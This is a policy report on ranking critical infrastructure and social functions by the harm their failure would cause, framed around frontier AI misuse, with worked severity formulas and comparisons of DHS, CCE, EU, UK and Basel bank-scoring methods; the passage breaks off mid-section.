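# Which societal systems could misuse of frontier AI damage most, and who has reason to protect them

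## Why rank systems by possible harm before the threat is known?

Consequence-first assessment ranks the systems a society depends on by the harm their failure would cause, before anyone asks who might make them fail or how. Engineers at a US government laboratory developed one version for electricity, water and gas utilities. The approach is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because nobody can list in advance all the attacks these models will make possible, whereas people already know a good deal about what happens to a town without water.

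This report concerns misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, adds that the user acts against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets an AI system's help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The paper distinguishes misuse from mistakes, where an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The same homes could lose power in both cases, which is one reason to study the failure separately from its cause.

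A critical function is a service society relies on, such as supplying water or settling payments. The system owner is the company or public body that runs the function and decides how much protection it gets. In the United States, about 85 per cent of owners are private, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The AI developer is the company that trains and releases frontier AI models, and it decides what safeguards they carry and who may use them. Neither the system owner nor the AI developer controls the other's safeguards.

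### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Official risk analysis splits risk into parts. The US Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2010), defines risk in its *Risk Lexicon* as the potential for an unwanted outcome, and treats it as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For misuse, a threat is an actor with the intent and ability to make a system fail. Vulnerability is how easily the system can fail. Consequence is the harm that follows once it has failed, whatever made it fail. To calculate with these, DHS turns the threat of a deliberate attack into the probability that someone attempts it, and vulnerability into the probability that the attempt succeeds. The simplest formula then multiplies the three:

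Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Suppose a house sits behind a levee. The river reaches a dangerous height in one year out of 50, the levee fails one time in ten when that happens, and a flood does $300,000 of damage. The expected loss is 1/50 × 1/10 × $300,000, or $600 a year.

The National Research Council committee breaks flood risk down in the same way and rated the department's models of natural hazards near the state of the art. For terrorism, it accepted the division into threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way of thinking but rejected multiplying the three to calculate risk, because the formula treats them as independent. Unlike a river, an attacker can respond to defences by choosing a weaker target. DHS calls this threat shifting: if barriers go up around one of several neighbouring government buildings, an attacker may pick another. A system whose failure would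 hurt more people may also draw more attackers, so that the threat grows with the consequence. Flood risk involves some feedback too, since better levees encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the losses when a levee fails.

### Starting from the model or from the function

An AI developer usually begins with the model and the people who might misuse it. In the process Shah and colleagues describe, analysts ask which capabilities a model has, what kinds of attacker might want them and what those attackers would do. They use the answers to write realistic accounts of the most plausible routes to severe harm, including the expected damage. They then set a capability threshold, the point at which that kind of misuse could occur, and build test tasks that indicate whether a model has reached it. If the model has not reached the threshold, the developer can argue that it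 cannot cause the harm and needs no special mitigations. If it has, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access and protects its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) against theft.

This order is sensible for a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards before release. It is much less useful to a government choosing which waterworks should have a spare pump. It also identifies only the harms that could come from attack routes someone has already thought of.

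Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) describes the first phase of Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a method for infrastructure owners. This phase, called consequence prioritization, concentrates on what a damaging event would do to critical functions and services. The method assumes that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a critical system will get into the network, so there is little point in starting with a debate about how likely a break-in is. Instead, owners first examine their own operations for high-impact events and identify the devices and components that make such events possible. They then consider plausible attack paths, followed by protections and tripwires.

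*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) introduces the method through light switches, taps and gas burners, each of which depends on a chain of digital and physical processes that the customer never sees. A water company using the method would start with an outcome the town could not withstand, such as a week without safe water, and ask what equipment would have to fail to cause it. The answer might be a handful of pumps with no spares. That finding would hold whether hostile software, a flood or a careless contractor stopped the pumps.

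But an owner deciding which outcomes are unbearable may consider only harm to its own property. The National Research Council committee gives the example of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which did not try to model wider social disruption when it estimated the consequences of an attack on one of its facilities. Its mandate was to limit physical damage to property under its control. The committee thought this analysis might be good from the management's standpoint but inadequate for judging the real risk. Ranking systems for a whole society means also counting the harm beyond the owner's property.

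### Models change faster than pumps

The main reason to rank systems by possible harm first is that AI abilities are changing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reported in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents could also find previously unknown flaws in software, which helps both defenders who patch them and attackers who exploit them. The report also describes performance as "jagged", because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. This makes it hard to predict the next new ability from the last one.

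Pumps, transformers and payment systems take years to replace. An owner has to find the budget, order the equipment, and install and test it without cutting off customers, and the new equipment then stays in use for a long time. Suppose a utility starts a five-year programme in 2026 and designs it around what models could do that February. By the time it finishes, several generations of models will have come and gone, but the town will need water much as it did before. Spending that takes years should be based on the part of the risk that stays reasonably stable for years, which is usually the consequences of an attack or failure. Those consequences do change, for instance when hospitals move their records to an outside computing provider, but mostly only as fast as contracts are signed and infrastructure is built.

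Planners faced the same difficulty with terrorism, because a list of attack scenarios based on what analysts know today leaves out attacks nobody has seen yet. The National Research Council committee reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the US disaster agency, therefore cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its security grant programmes. The committee was wary of adding imagined attacks to the list instead, since long lists of speculative scenarios rest on many assumptions and can disrupt planning more than they help it. It called the modelling of new threats a large unsolved question. FEMA's change shows that officials distrusted their own forecasts of attackers enough to rely on them less, but it does not prove that the money was then better allocated.

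Counting every cause of failure together can also make the total risk less sensitive to the estimated chance of an attack, as an example from the DHS lexicon illustrates. A hypothetical system has a 20 per cent chance of damage from a natural disaster and a 5 per cent chance that someone attacks it. Staff fail to stop an attack one time in ten and security equipment fails three times in ten, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0015. The chance of damage from either cause is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or about 20.12 per cent. Doubling the chance that someone attacks to 10 per cent raises the total only to 20.24 per cent.

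Real systems will not have such convenient numbers, and AI could raise both the number of attempted attacks and their chance of success. But where storms, errors and attacks can all cause the same outage, a spare transformer helps with all of them, so the plan depends less on guessing correctly about attackers.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Planners can use a ranking to decide where to look. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is a useful guide to what they might do there. It traces an AI harm through a chain of events: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Work on the risks of more advanced AI has tended to focus on the start of this chain, by changing what models can do or limiting who gets them.

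Bernardi and colleagues doubt that restricting models will be enough, partly because the price of building one keeps falling. By one estimate they cite, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford to train capable models, some will release them without safeguards, and small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove safeguards cheaply. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it will also hinder medical students.

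They therefore want developers' safeguards to have a complement in adaptation, which means taking an AI capability and its spread as given and changing the rest of society so that less harm results. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid can illustrate the forms it takes:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Governments agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, and agencies get better at detecting intruders.
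- Defence accepts that the attempt will happen and lowers its chance of success. Grid companies use AI to find and patch weaknesses, and warn one another about intrusions.
- Remedy limits the damage once the power is off. Hospitals switch to backup supplies, engineers follow a restart plan they have rehearsed, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

The less planners know about the attacker, the more they have to rely on measures that limit the harm after an attack. The threat of prosecution deters only people who fear it, and a patch closes only particular flaws, whereas a hospital's backup generator will run no matter what cut the power. Generators don't make attacks rarer, though, and no city would want to depend on them for its everyday power.

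Bernardi and colleagues start their planning cycle with a threat model, a map of how a given AI system might lead to harm, rather than with the consequences. They make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. They advise anyone applying the framework to fix one use, harm or impact and work out the other steps from it. A planner could therefore fix the impact, such as a city without electricity for a week, and reason backwards.

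A plain-language companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares adaptation with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison suggests that adaptation can work but can also be slow, since cars had been on the roads for decades by then. The essay acknowledges that AI is harder to adapt to because it spreads so fast and so widely.

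Bengio and colleagues describe a similar idea, societal resilience, which they define as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly, for a society's capacity to adapt. In a cyberattack, for example, stronger log-in checks help an organisation resist. It can absorb the attack by isolating the infected part of its network while backup equipment keeps critical operations going, and recover by rebuilding its systems from offline copies. Adapting includes reporting the incident so that other organisations can learn from it. Bengio and colleagues note that research on disasters, climate and health suggests such measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, but there is little concrete evidence yet for harms from AI.

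### What "independent of current threats" claims

A ranking is independent of current threats only in the sense that analysts estimate the harm of a failure before naming an attacker or a technique. They therefore don't have to redo the list each time a new model comes out. Owners who follow the Idaho method still study attack paths after working out which events would do the most harm. FEMA gave threat less weight but did not set it to zero.

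A ranking by consequence therefore differs from a ranking by risk. A dam whose failure would drown a valley but whose gates move only by hand would rank near the top by consequence, but might rank much lower by risk from cyberattack. Its owner would want to know both rankings before spending money. Knowing the threats and vulnerabilities also helps owners decide what kind of protection to buy. For example, a spare pump does not prevent the theft of customer records, and a stronger password does not stop a dishonest employee who already has it.

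An estimate of harm also depends partly on assumptions about what could cause it. An analyst has to assume how much of a system fails and for how long, since losing one pump for an hour does much less harm than losing every pump for a month. Scoring methods can make this assumption visible by fixing the size of the failure in advance. But choosing "every pump, for a month" still assumes that something could do that much damage, and for some systems that is the most doubtful part of the estimate.

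## What should be ranked: sectors, facilities or functions?

Analysts have to decide what counts as a system before they can assume how much of it fails. A ranking could list a city's electricity as part of the energy sector, as a substation, as a power company or as the delivery of electricity. US officials have used all four kinds of unit, and each leads to a different view of which losses would harm society most.

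Rankings by sector, facility or function share a starting point in a law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes this definition as consequence-oriented.

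### The official definitions

The broadest unit is the sector, which federal planners define as "a logical collection of assets, systems, or networks" with a common function for the economy, government or society. As of 2026, the United States has 16, including energy, dams, financial services and commercial facilities. Each has at least one lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for finance. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least 12 changes since 1996 to what the government treated as a sector. Not all of them reflected a new view of the possible harm. In 2013, for example, the separate postal sector was merged into transport, though people needed postal services as much as before.

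Facilities, which officials call assets, are the most concrete unit. Since 2007 Congress has required the Department of Homeland Security to keep a classified list of assets whose disruption or destruction would have catastrophic national or regional effects. State governments nominate most of the candidates for the wider database from which the list is drawn.

A newer option is to rank companies. In 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 22, which told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal coordinator for infrastructure protection, to identify Systemically Important Entities. These are organisations that own, operate or otherwise control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. The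 memorandum's standing is uncertain. According to Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, a 2025 executive order gave officials until that September to review it, and the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the resulting policies were not yet available.

In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, which it defines as functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the same things the 2001 law protects. They are grouped under four verbs (connect, distribute, manage and supply) and include supplying water, providing medical care and settling payments. On this view, a generator matters only because it helps keep electricity flowing. The word "corruption" also covers services that keep running but give wrong results, such as a payment system that credits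 the wrong accounts. The 2001 law's wording, "incapacity or destruction", better fits equipment that stops working, such as a burnt-out transformer. CISA was still using the functions in 2026 to study how systems depend on one another, and RAND researchers have used them to compare climate risks.

### Paying for a prescription

Suppose a woman collects blood-pressure tablets from her local pharmacy. The pharmacist looks up the prescription and sends a claim to her insurer through a claims-processing company. The insurer replies within seconds that the woman owes $12, and she pays by card. Every step needs electricity and a working network.

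| Unit | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Which agencies to call: Health and Human Services about the pharmacy, the Treasury about the card payment, the Department of Energy about the power | The claims processor, which links the health and financial sectors and may serve most pharmacies in the state |
| Facility | Which building needs a generator or a flood wall | Software that runs in many buildings at once, and the other pharmacy down the street |
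| Company | The processor that thousands of pharmacies share, and the managers who could pay for a backup | The processor's own suppliers, and which of its services patients really need |
| Function | That she needs the tablets today but could pay next week | Who has to act, since nobody owns "paying for medicine" |

If the claims processor stops working, an analyst with a list of facilities may see nothing wrong, because every building is intact. An analyst who starts from the function will notice a cheap remedy: pharmacies could agree in advance to hand out tablets and send the claims later. This would work while the pharmacies could afford to restock without being paid, perhaps a few weeks for a small shop. To find out how long, the analyst has to look at the companies themselves.

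It therefore makes sense to rank functions first, then find the companies that provide them, and then the equipment those companies could not quickly replace. CISA took the first two steps when it chose about 100 companies for talks about security in 2026. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported in November that a government working group first identified the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then checked these companies against five to six years of intelligence about what hostile hackers seemed to value. It gave priority to companies that appeared in both, and brought in the lead agencies for their sectors.

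Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, acknowledged that 100 companies would not be enough. If a port is especially important, he said, CISA also needs to talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers. A list of companies has to grow like this because the most important supplier may be one that nobody thought to include.

Using intelligence as a filter creates another gap, because a company whose failure would be disastrous misses the first round of talks if no known adversary has shown an interest in it. The filter fits CISA's wider strategy. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reported in October 2026 that the agency plans to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm. It will also help the White House build a National Risk Register.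 Filtering is reasonable for an agency that can hold only a limited number of meetings, but a ranking meant to stay useful as attackers change should also keep the unfiltered list.

### The National Asset Database

The Department of Homeland Security's early attempt to list facilities went badly. Its National Asset Database held 160 assets in 2003. From 2004 the department asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069. That year the department's inspector general reviewed it and found nuclear power plants and dams listed alongside petting zoos and water parks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review found many "unusual, or out-of-place" entries and no assurance that the truly critical assets were included.

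The department had not standardised how places should report their assets. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations individually. A difference in the number of entries between the two cities would therefore have mostly reflected how they reported.

Local officials were also poorly placed to judge national importance. They knew which places mattered to their own town but couldn't easily compare them with a dam three states away, and adding another entry took almost no effort. Closing a petting zoo wouldn't stop any service outside it, but a local official may well see one full of children as a place to protect from terrorists.

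Congress ordered quality controls in 2007. After 2009 the department judged nominations for its priority list against thresholds for four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the highest category. It was clearly better than the earlier list, which had included petting zoos, but some states declined to take part, and several said they lacked the expertise to model the failure of a complex system. CISA staff and others told congressional auditors in 2022 that the results were "of little use".

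Stricter thresholds could not solve this problem. A state cannot tell whether the loss of a pumping station would kill enough people to qualify unless it knows who gets water from it, whether another station could supply them and how long repairs would take. Allied planners in the Second World War had similar trouble when they looked for the factories whose destruction would cripple the German economy. Bombers often hit their targets, but the economy adapted and the bombing lost much of its intended effect.

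A very long inventory can still help if nobody treats it as a ranking. Another federal database, Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, has hundreds of map layers, including truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals, so that emergency managers can find places that become important only in a particular disaster. A cruise terminal might shelter people after a hurricane, but that alone does not mean it needs special protection all year.

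### How the EU and the UK choose

The European Union concentrates on providers. Its Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers 11 sectors and gave member states until July 2026 to identify their critical entities. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it operates and has its critical infrastructure in the country, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service or other essential services that depend on it. To decide what is significant, governments consider:

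- how many people rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how severe and how long the effects could be for the economy, society, the environment, public safety and health;
- the provider's share of the market;
- the area an incident could affect, including across borders, with allowance for isolated places such as islands;
- how important the provider is for keeping the service at an adequate level, given the alternatives.

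Market share and the availability of alternatives help measure substitutability, which is how easily users can get the same service elsewhere when a provider fails. By these criteria, a claims processor with 200 staff could matter more than a supermarket chain with 50,000, because shoppers can go to another supermarket. A cyber incident reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024 relies more on size. It would cover companies in critical sectors that exceed a set number of employees or level of revenue, along with some others that meet separate criteria, such as makers of certain drugs. Officials were still inviting comments on the rule in February 2026.

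The UK defines its critical national infrastructure more broadly, to include facilities, systems, networks and processes, as well as the essential workers who run them. These are critical if their loss or compromise could have a major detrimental impact on essential services, taking into account casualties and significant economic or social effects, or a significant impact on national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. Including workers makes sense because a water plant with working pumps will still stop if all its operators are ill. But the definition gives no numbers for "major" or "significant", so two analysts could apply it to the same plant and disagree. In 2024 the UK government added data centres to its critical national infrastructure.

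### Should AI be a sector of its own?

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in *The Invisible Backbone* that the president make it one. The proposal treats AI as something whose failure could do harm, whether or not an attacker uses AI to cause that failure.

The group applies four tests, which it condenses from five questions CISA drafted for judging new sectors:

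1. The candidate is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption would have a debilitating impact on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with being a sector.

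Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI. That includes models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. An on-site power plant built for an AI data centre would count, but the wider electricity system would not. This boundary is coherent enough to use, though an ordinary data centre that also runs AI for some customers would be harder to classify.

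The evidence for debilitating harm is weaker. The group cites a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64 per cent of federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. But frequent use doesn't establish dependence, since a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without it. Banks' use of AI to detect fraud is a better example, because a bank that suddenly lost it might have to block legitimate payments or let fraudulent ones through. The group's best argument is that a handful of companies supply the models on which many other products run. A flaw in one model could therefore cause a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component. To establish how bad this would be, someone would have to estimate what would stop if a leading model were unavailable, or wrong, for a week.

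On the last two tests, the group argues that no agency has authority to match AI's risks, and that AI companies have reason to protect their own property but not the systems beyond it. Designation would bring a lead agency, incident reporting and shared intelligence. Choosing that agency might be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, as SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* points out.

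CISA had suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as new sectors, but the White House added neither in 2024. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The decision is an awkward precedent for making AI a sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no comparable regulator and faces distinctive dangers, such as tampering with the data used to train a model. Still, the officials' reasoning about space seems to apply to AI, since banks, hospitals and power companies all use AI within sectors that already have lead agencies.

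The precedent also shows why a list of sectors is a poor substitute for a ranking by consequence. The government's 2024 decision against creating a space sector did not make satellites less important. Some of CISA's tests concern how well existing arrangements work, so a system can fail them even if its loss would be disastrous.

The case for a narrower list predates the proposal. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 essay on plans to regulate AI used in infrastructure, argues that the existing sectors cover far too much. Official descriptions of them include perfume, vehicle paint, casinos, film and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. According to CISA documents, three of the sectors make up 25, 20 and 17.4 per cent of the US economy, though these shares may overlap. The essay says broad categories made sense for sharing information about threats but become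 a problem once Congress attaches legal duties to them, because a rule meant for power grids could end up covering driverless taxis.

The Mercatus Center wants Congress to set firm limits and concentrate on "systemically important critical infrastructure", an idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to advise on cyber strategy. The Center distrusts a list that CISA could extend at its own discretion. A similar problem of scope had already arisen during the pandemic, when some states wrote CISA's advisory guidelines on essential workers into their own workplace closure rules.

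The two positions overlap, because Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants officials to identify systemically important AI companies and to classify systems by their capability, use and possible impact on people. A sector might give those companies a single place in government to report an incident. But the shorter list is more useful for deciding what to protect first, because a chip designer, a recipe chatbot and a model that screens card payments would do very different amounts of harm if they failed.

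### Institutions without a single owner

Officials built most of these lists around things with an owner and a location, so social institutions fit them badly. Elections and education appear in the US sector list only as subsectors of Government Facilities. An analyst who starts from that list will consider polling places and school buildings, but not whether the losing side accepts the count. CISA's list of functions covers social institutions better because it includes conducting elections, enforcing the law, educating people and preserving constitutional rights. The EU directive covers public administration but excludes courts and parliaments. Neither the US sector list nor CISA's list of functions has a separate entry for journalism, although broadcasters appear as communications networks and commercial businesses.

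Responsibility is hard to assign because so many people share the work. In a US election, local officials run the polls, private companies supply the equipment, news organisations report the results and judges settle disputes. Better voting machines would not help a county stop a forged recording of a candidate from spreading the night before the vote. There is also a reason not to give such institutions a lead government agency, as water companies have. A newspaper that investigates the government may not want the government to assess its weaknesses or decide which of its services are essential.

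It is also hard to tell when the service has failed. A water outage begins when the pressure drops and ends when safe water returns. But if forged recordings gradually lead half a town to distrust its newspaper, nobody can say when the service stopped or what would count as restoring it. Whether this kind of harm belongs on the same scale as a power cut is a separate problem, but analysts can at least make the function specific enough to observe. For example, they can replace "trust in democracy", which is too vague, with "publish a vote count that the losing side can check, before the legal deadline", which a particular official is responsible for doing.

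## How can severity be estimated without assuming a particular attacker?

Once analysts have chosen a function and decided what would count as its failure, they can estimate the harm from six quantities. Each means the same thing after a flood as after a cyberattack:

- People affected: everyone who loses the service, including people who have never heard of the provider.
- Harm per person per day: what a day without the service costs an average user in money, time or health.
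- Substitutability: what share of those users can switch to another provider.
- Recovery time: how long it takes from the failure until users have acceptable service again.
- Delay before harm begins: how long stocks, batteries or savings keep users going. A hospital with two days of generator fuel loses little on the first day of a power cut.
- Irreversibility: how much of the harm remains after the service returns. A shop can replace spoiled food, but nothing brings back a patient who died.

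The first five fit into a simple formula:

Harm = people affected × share who cannot switch × harm per person per day × (recovery time − delay)

If the service returns before the stocks run out, the harm is zero. Analysts have to add irreversible harm separately, because it does not stop when the service returns.

### Two invented outages

The figures in this example are fictional. System A serves 2 million people and is down for three days. System B serves 200,000 people but is down for 60 days because a damaged part is hard to replace. Neither has any stocks to delay the harm.

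| | System A | System B | System B if half its users switch supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without service | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm per person per day | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| Harm per day | $80 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Days without service | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Total harm | $240 million | $720 million | $360 million |

A's failure does far more harm per day, but B's does more in total because B takes longer to recover. This holds even if half of B's users find another supplier. An official who looked only at the number of customers or the first day's losses would miss this and protect A first.

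A rough estimate can be useful. With half its users gone, B's losses pass A's after 40 days. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether the replacement part will take more than 40 days to arrive, not whether it will take 60 or 90.

The same figures help in choosing a remedy. Two days of stored supplies would cut A's losses from $240 million to $80 million. They would cut B's losses only from $360 million to $348 million, so B needs a spare part instead.

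The formula makes the generous assumptions that the sixtieth day is no worse than the first and that the other supplier has room for 100,000 new customers. It also leaves out harm passed on to other systems, such as when a factory closes because its workers have no water.

### Where a daily figure comes from

FEMA uses estimates of the daily loss from service outages to judge applications for disaster-protection grants. Its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) puts the loss at $199 per person per day for electricity, $141 for communications and information technology, $138 for drinking water and $66 for wastewater. Each figure adds the effect on economic activity to the effect on households, and none depends on what caused the outage. FEMA does not endorse using the figures outside its grant programmes, and its *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis* lists a newer edition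 of the report.

The figure for communications is $3 higher than the figure for drinking water. That may be about right for a one-day outage, when people can drink bottled water but cannot work without a network. After a month, few households would choose internet access over running water. A flat daily rate doesn't reflect this change, so for long outages an analyst would want a rate that rises with time.

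Some of the inputs are conventions. FEMA values an hour that someone spends cleaning up after a disaster at $40.23, which is what an hour of work costs a private employer on average, reasoning that an hour of leisure is worth as much as an hour of work. But it values an hour of personal travel in a traffic delay at half that amount. Both choices have an economic rationale, and both affect the total.

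### Idaho National Laboratory's method

Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, the method for infrastructure owners introduced earlier, assumes the same attacker for every event. Idaho National Laboratory tells teams to imagine an intruder who is already inside, has every password, understands the equipment and can pay for whatever expertise is needed. Differences in estimated severity between events therefore come from their consequences. A plant's defences, however strong, do not lower the estimate at this stage.

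The method has four phases:

1. Consequence prioritization. The team agrees on what counts as unbearable, for example an outage on its power lines that costs more than $1 million to repair. It lists events that would cross that line, scores them and asks senior managers to confirm the result.
2. System-of-systems analysis. The team maps the equipment, suppliers and procedures behind each of the worst events, and looks for anything the organisation trusts without checking. It has to plan how to protect these documents before it collects them, since together they would be valuable to an attacker.
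3. Consequence-based targeting. The team works out what an attacker would have to know and reach to cause the event. Defenders learn where they could block an attack or notice one early.
4. Mitigations and protections. Protections make the event impossible by cyber means alone. Where that is impractical, mitigations help the owner detect an attack, contain it or recover sooner.

The laboratory gives the example of protecting a storage tank whose pump is controlled by a computer. If overfilling the tank would be disastrous, the owner can fit a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. The switch would also work if an operator made a mistake.

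In the first phase, the team compares events by scoring each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria and multiplying each score by a weight. The laboratory's example uses six criteria that electricity specialists developed. It applies them to an accident in which a power interruption at a new plant badly damaged a steam turbine, causing $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns a 5 | Turbine accident |
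|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3 | More than 1,500 megawatts of customers' demand goes unserved | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | Customers wait five days or more for full service, or supply is down for over a month | 5 |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Damage to many widely scattered devices, with no known date for recovery | 3 |
| System integrity | 2 | The owner can restart the system but does not trust it | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | A definite risk that may include one or more deaths | 1 |
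| Cost | 1 | The owner runs out of cash and may go bankrupt | 3 |

The accident scores (3 × 1) + (3 × 5) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 38 of a possible 70 points, or 54 per cent. It gets only 1 for area because the utility could supply its customers in other ways, so the area score takes substitutability into account. The team could score the accident in the same way as an attack, even though no attacker was involved.

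The method still depends partly on the cause, though. Teams drop any event that nobody could cause by cyber means, so the list would exclude the hand-operated dam from the first section. "Attack breadth" also fits software better than it fits a flood, because software can fail in thousands of identical devices at once.

A bigger difficulty for a society-wide ranking is that the scores are capped, so a five-day outage and a 60-day outage both get 5 for duration. Suppose A and B are electricity companies and each customer uses about one kilowatt. A's outage leaves 2,000 megawatts of demand unserved for three days, which scores 5 for area and 3 for duration. B's leaves 200 megawatts unserved for 60 days, which scores 1 for area and 5 for duration. On these two criteria, A gets 24 points and B gets 18, although B's outage did three times as much harm in the first calculation. The scale reduces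 a twentyfold difference in duration to the difference between 3 and 5. Adding the scores also lets A's size offset its short outage, whereas in the formula a short outage reduces the harm to every customer.

This matters less to a single utility, which may be unable to withstand anything over five days. The laboratory expects owners to choose criteria and thresholds that suit them. The laboratory's example measures cost against the owner's balance sheet, so the same loss can score higher at a small utility than at a large one. A government using the method would have to count the cost to everyone instead, and extend the duration scale to months.

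### How regulators score banks

Bank regulators have for years ranked banks by the damage their failure would cause, and the rankings affect how much capital a bank must hold. The method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of supervisors and central banks. The version of its *Global systemically important banks* in force in 2026 states that the score should measure how a bank's failure would affect the world's financial system and economy, rather than how likely the bank is to fail.

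Nobody can observe that impact in advance, so the Committee uses 13 indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for it. They fall into five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the score:

- size, measured by the bank's total exposures;
- cross-border activity;
- interconnectedness, such as how much the bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms;
- substitutability, measured by its role in payments, safekeeping of assets, trading and issuing securities;
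- complexity, such as its holdings of derivatives and of assets that are hard to value.

Complexity is partly a proxy for recovery time, because the Committee expects a complex bank to take longer to wind up. None of the indicators directly measures harm to a household that can't access its savings.

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size. Regulators then average the indicators within each category, with slightly different weights for substitutability, and average the five categories. A bank that scores above 130 goes on the list, and each further band of 100 points brings a higher capital requirement.

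The 2026 list of global systemic banks has 29 members, and JPMorgan ranks highest, with an extra capital requirement of 2.5 per cent (Stephen Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters, November 2026). The next band up, at 3.5 per cent, is kept empty to discourage banks from growing into it (Portfolio, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, 2026).

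Equally weighted categories can still have unequal influence, as the Committee found with substitutability. In 2013 it found that this category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets more than intended, so it capped the category at 500 points. A hypothetical bank that scores 1,000 for substitutability and 40 in each of the other four categories would average 232 without the cap, in the second band, and 132 with it, in the lowest band. The cap therefore lowers the scores of the banks whose customers would have most trouble finding an alternative. The Committee said it would look for a method that would let it remove the cap.

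The scores are also relative. If every bank in the sample doubled its exposures, none of their size scores would change, although a failure might do much more damage. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision points out that correcting one bank's data shifts the scores of all the others. The method can rank banks in a given year, but a government cannot use a bank's score of 300 to decide whether to protect that bank or a water company first.

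Its rules for human judgment would transfer more easily. Supervisors may override the indicators only in exceptional cases, with documented evidence about the impact of a failure. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to argue for a lower capital requirement than for a higher one. Similar rules would help with lists of infrastructure, where local officials may want to add their own town's facilities and owners may want to keep theirs off.

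### Measuring the society around the system

The same outage can do more harm in one country than in another, because hospitals have fewer spare beds or repair crews are scarce. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure such differences for the risks of advanced AI. They sort indicators into three groups:

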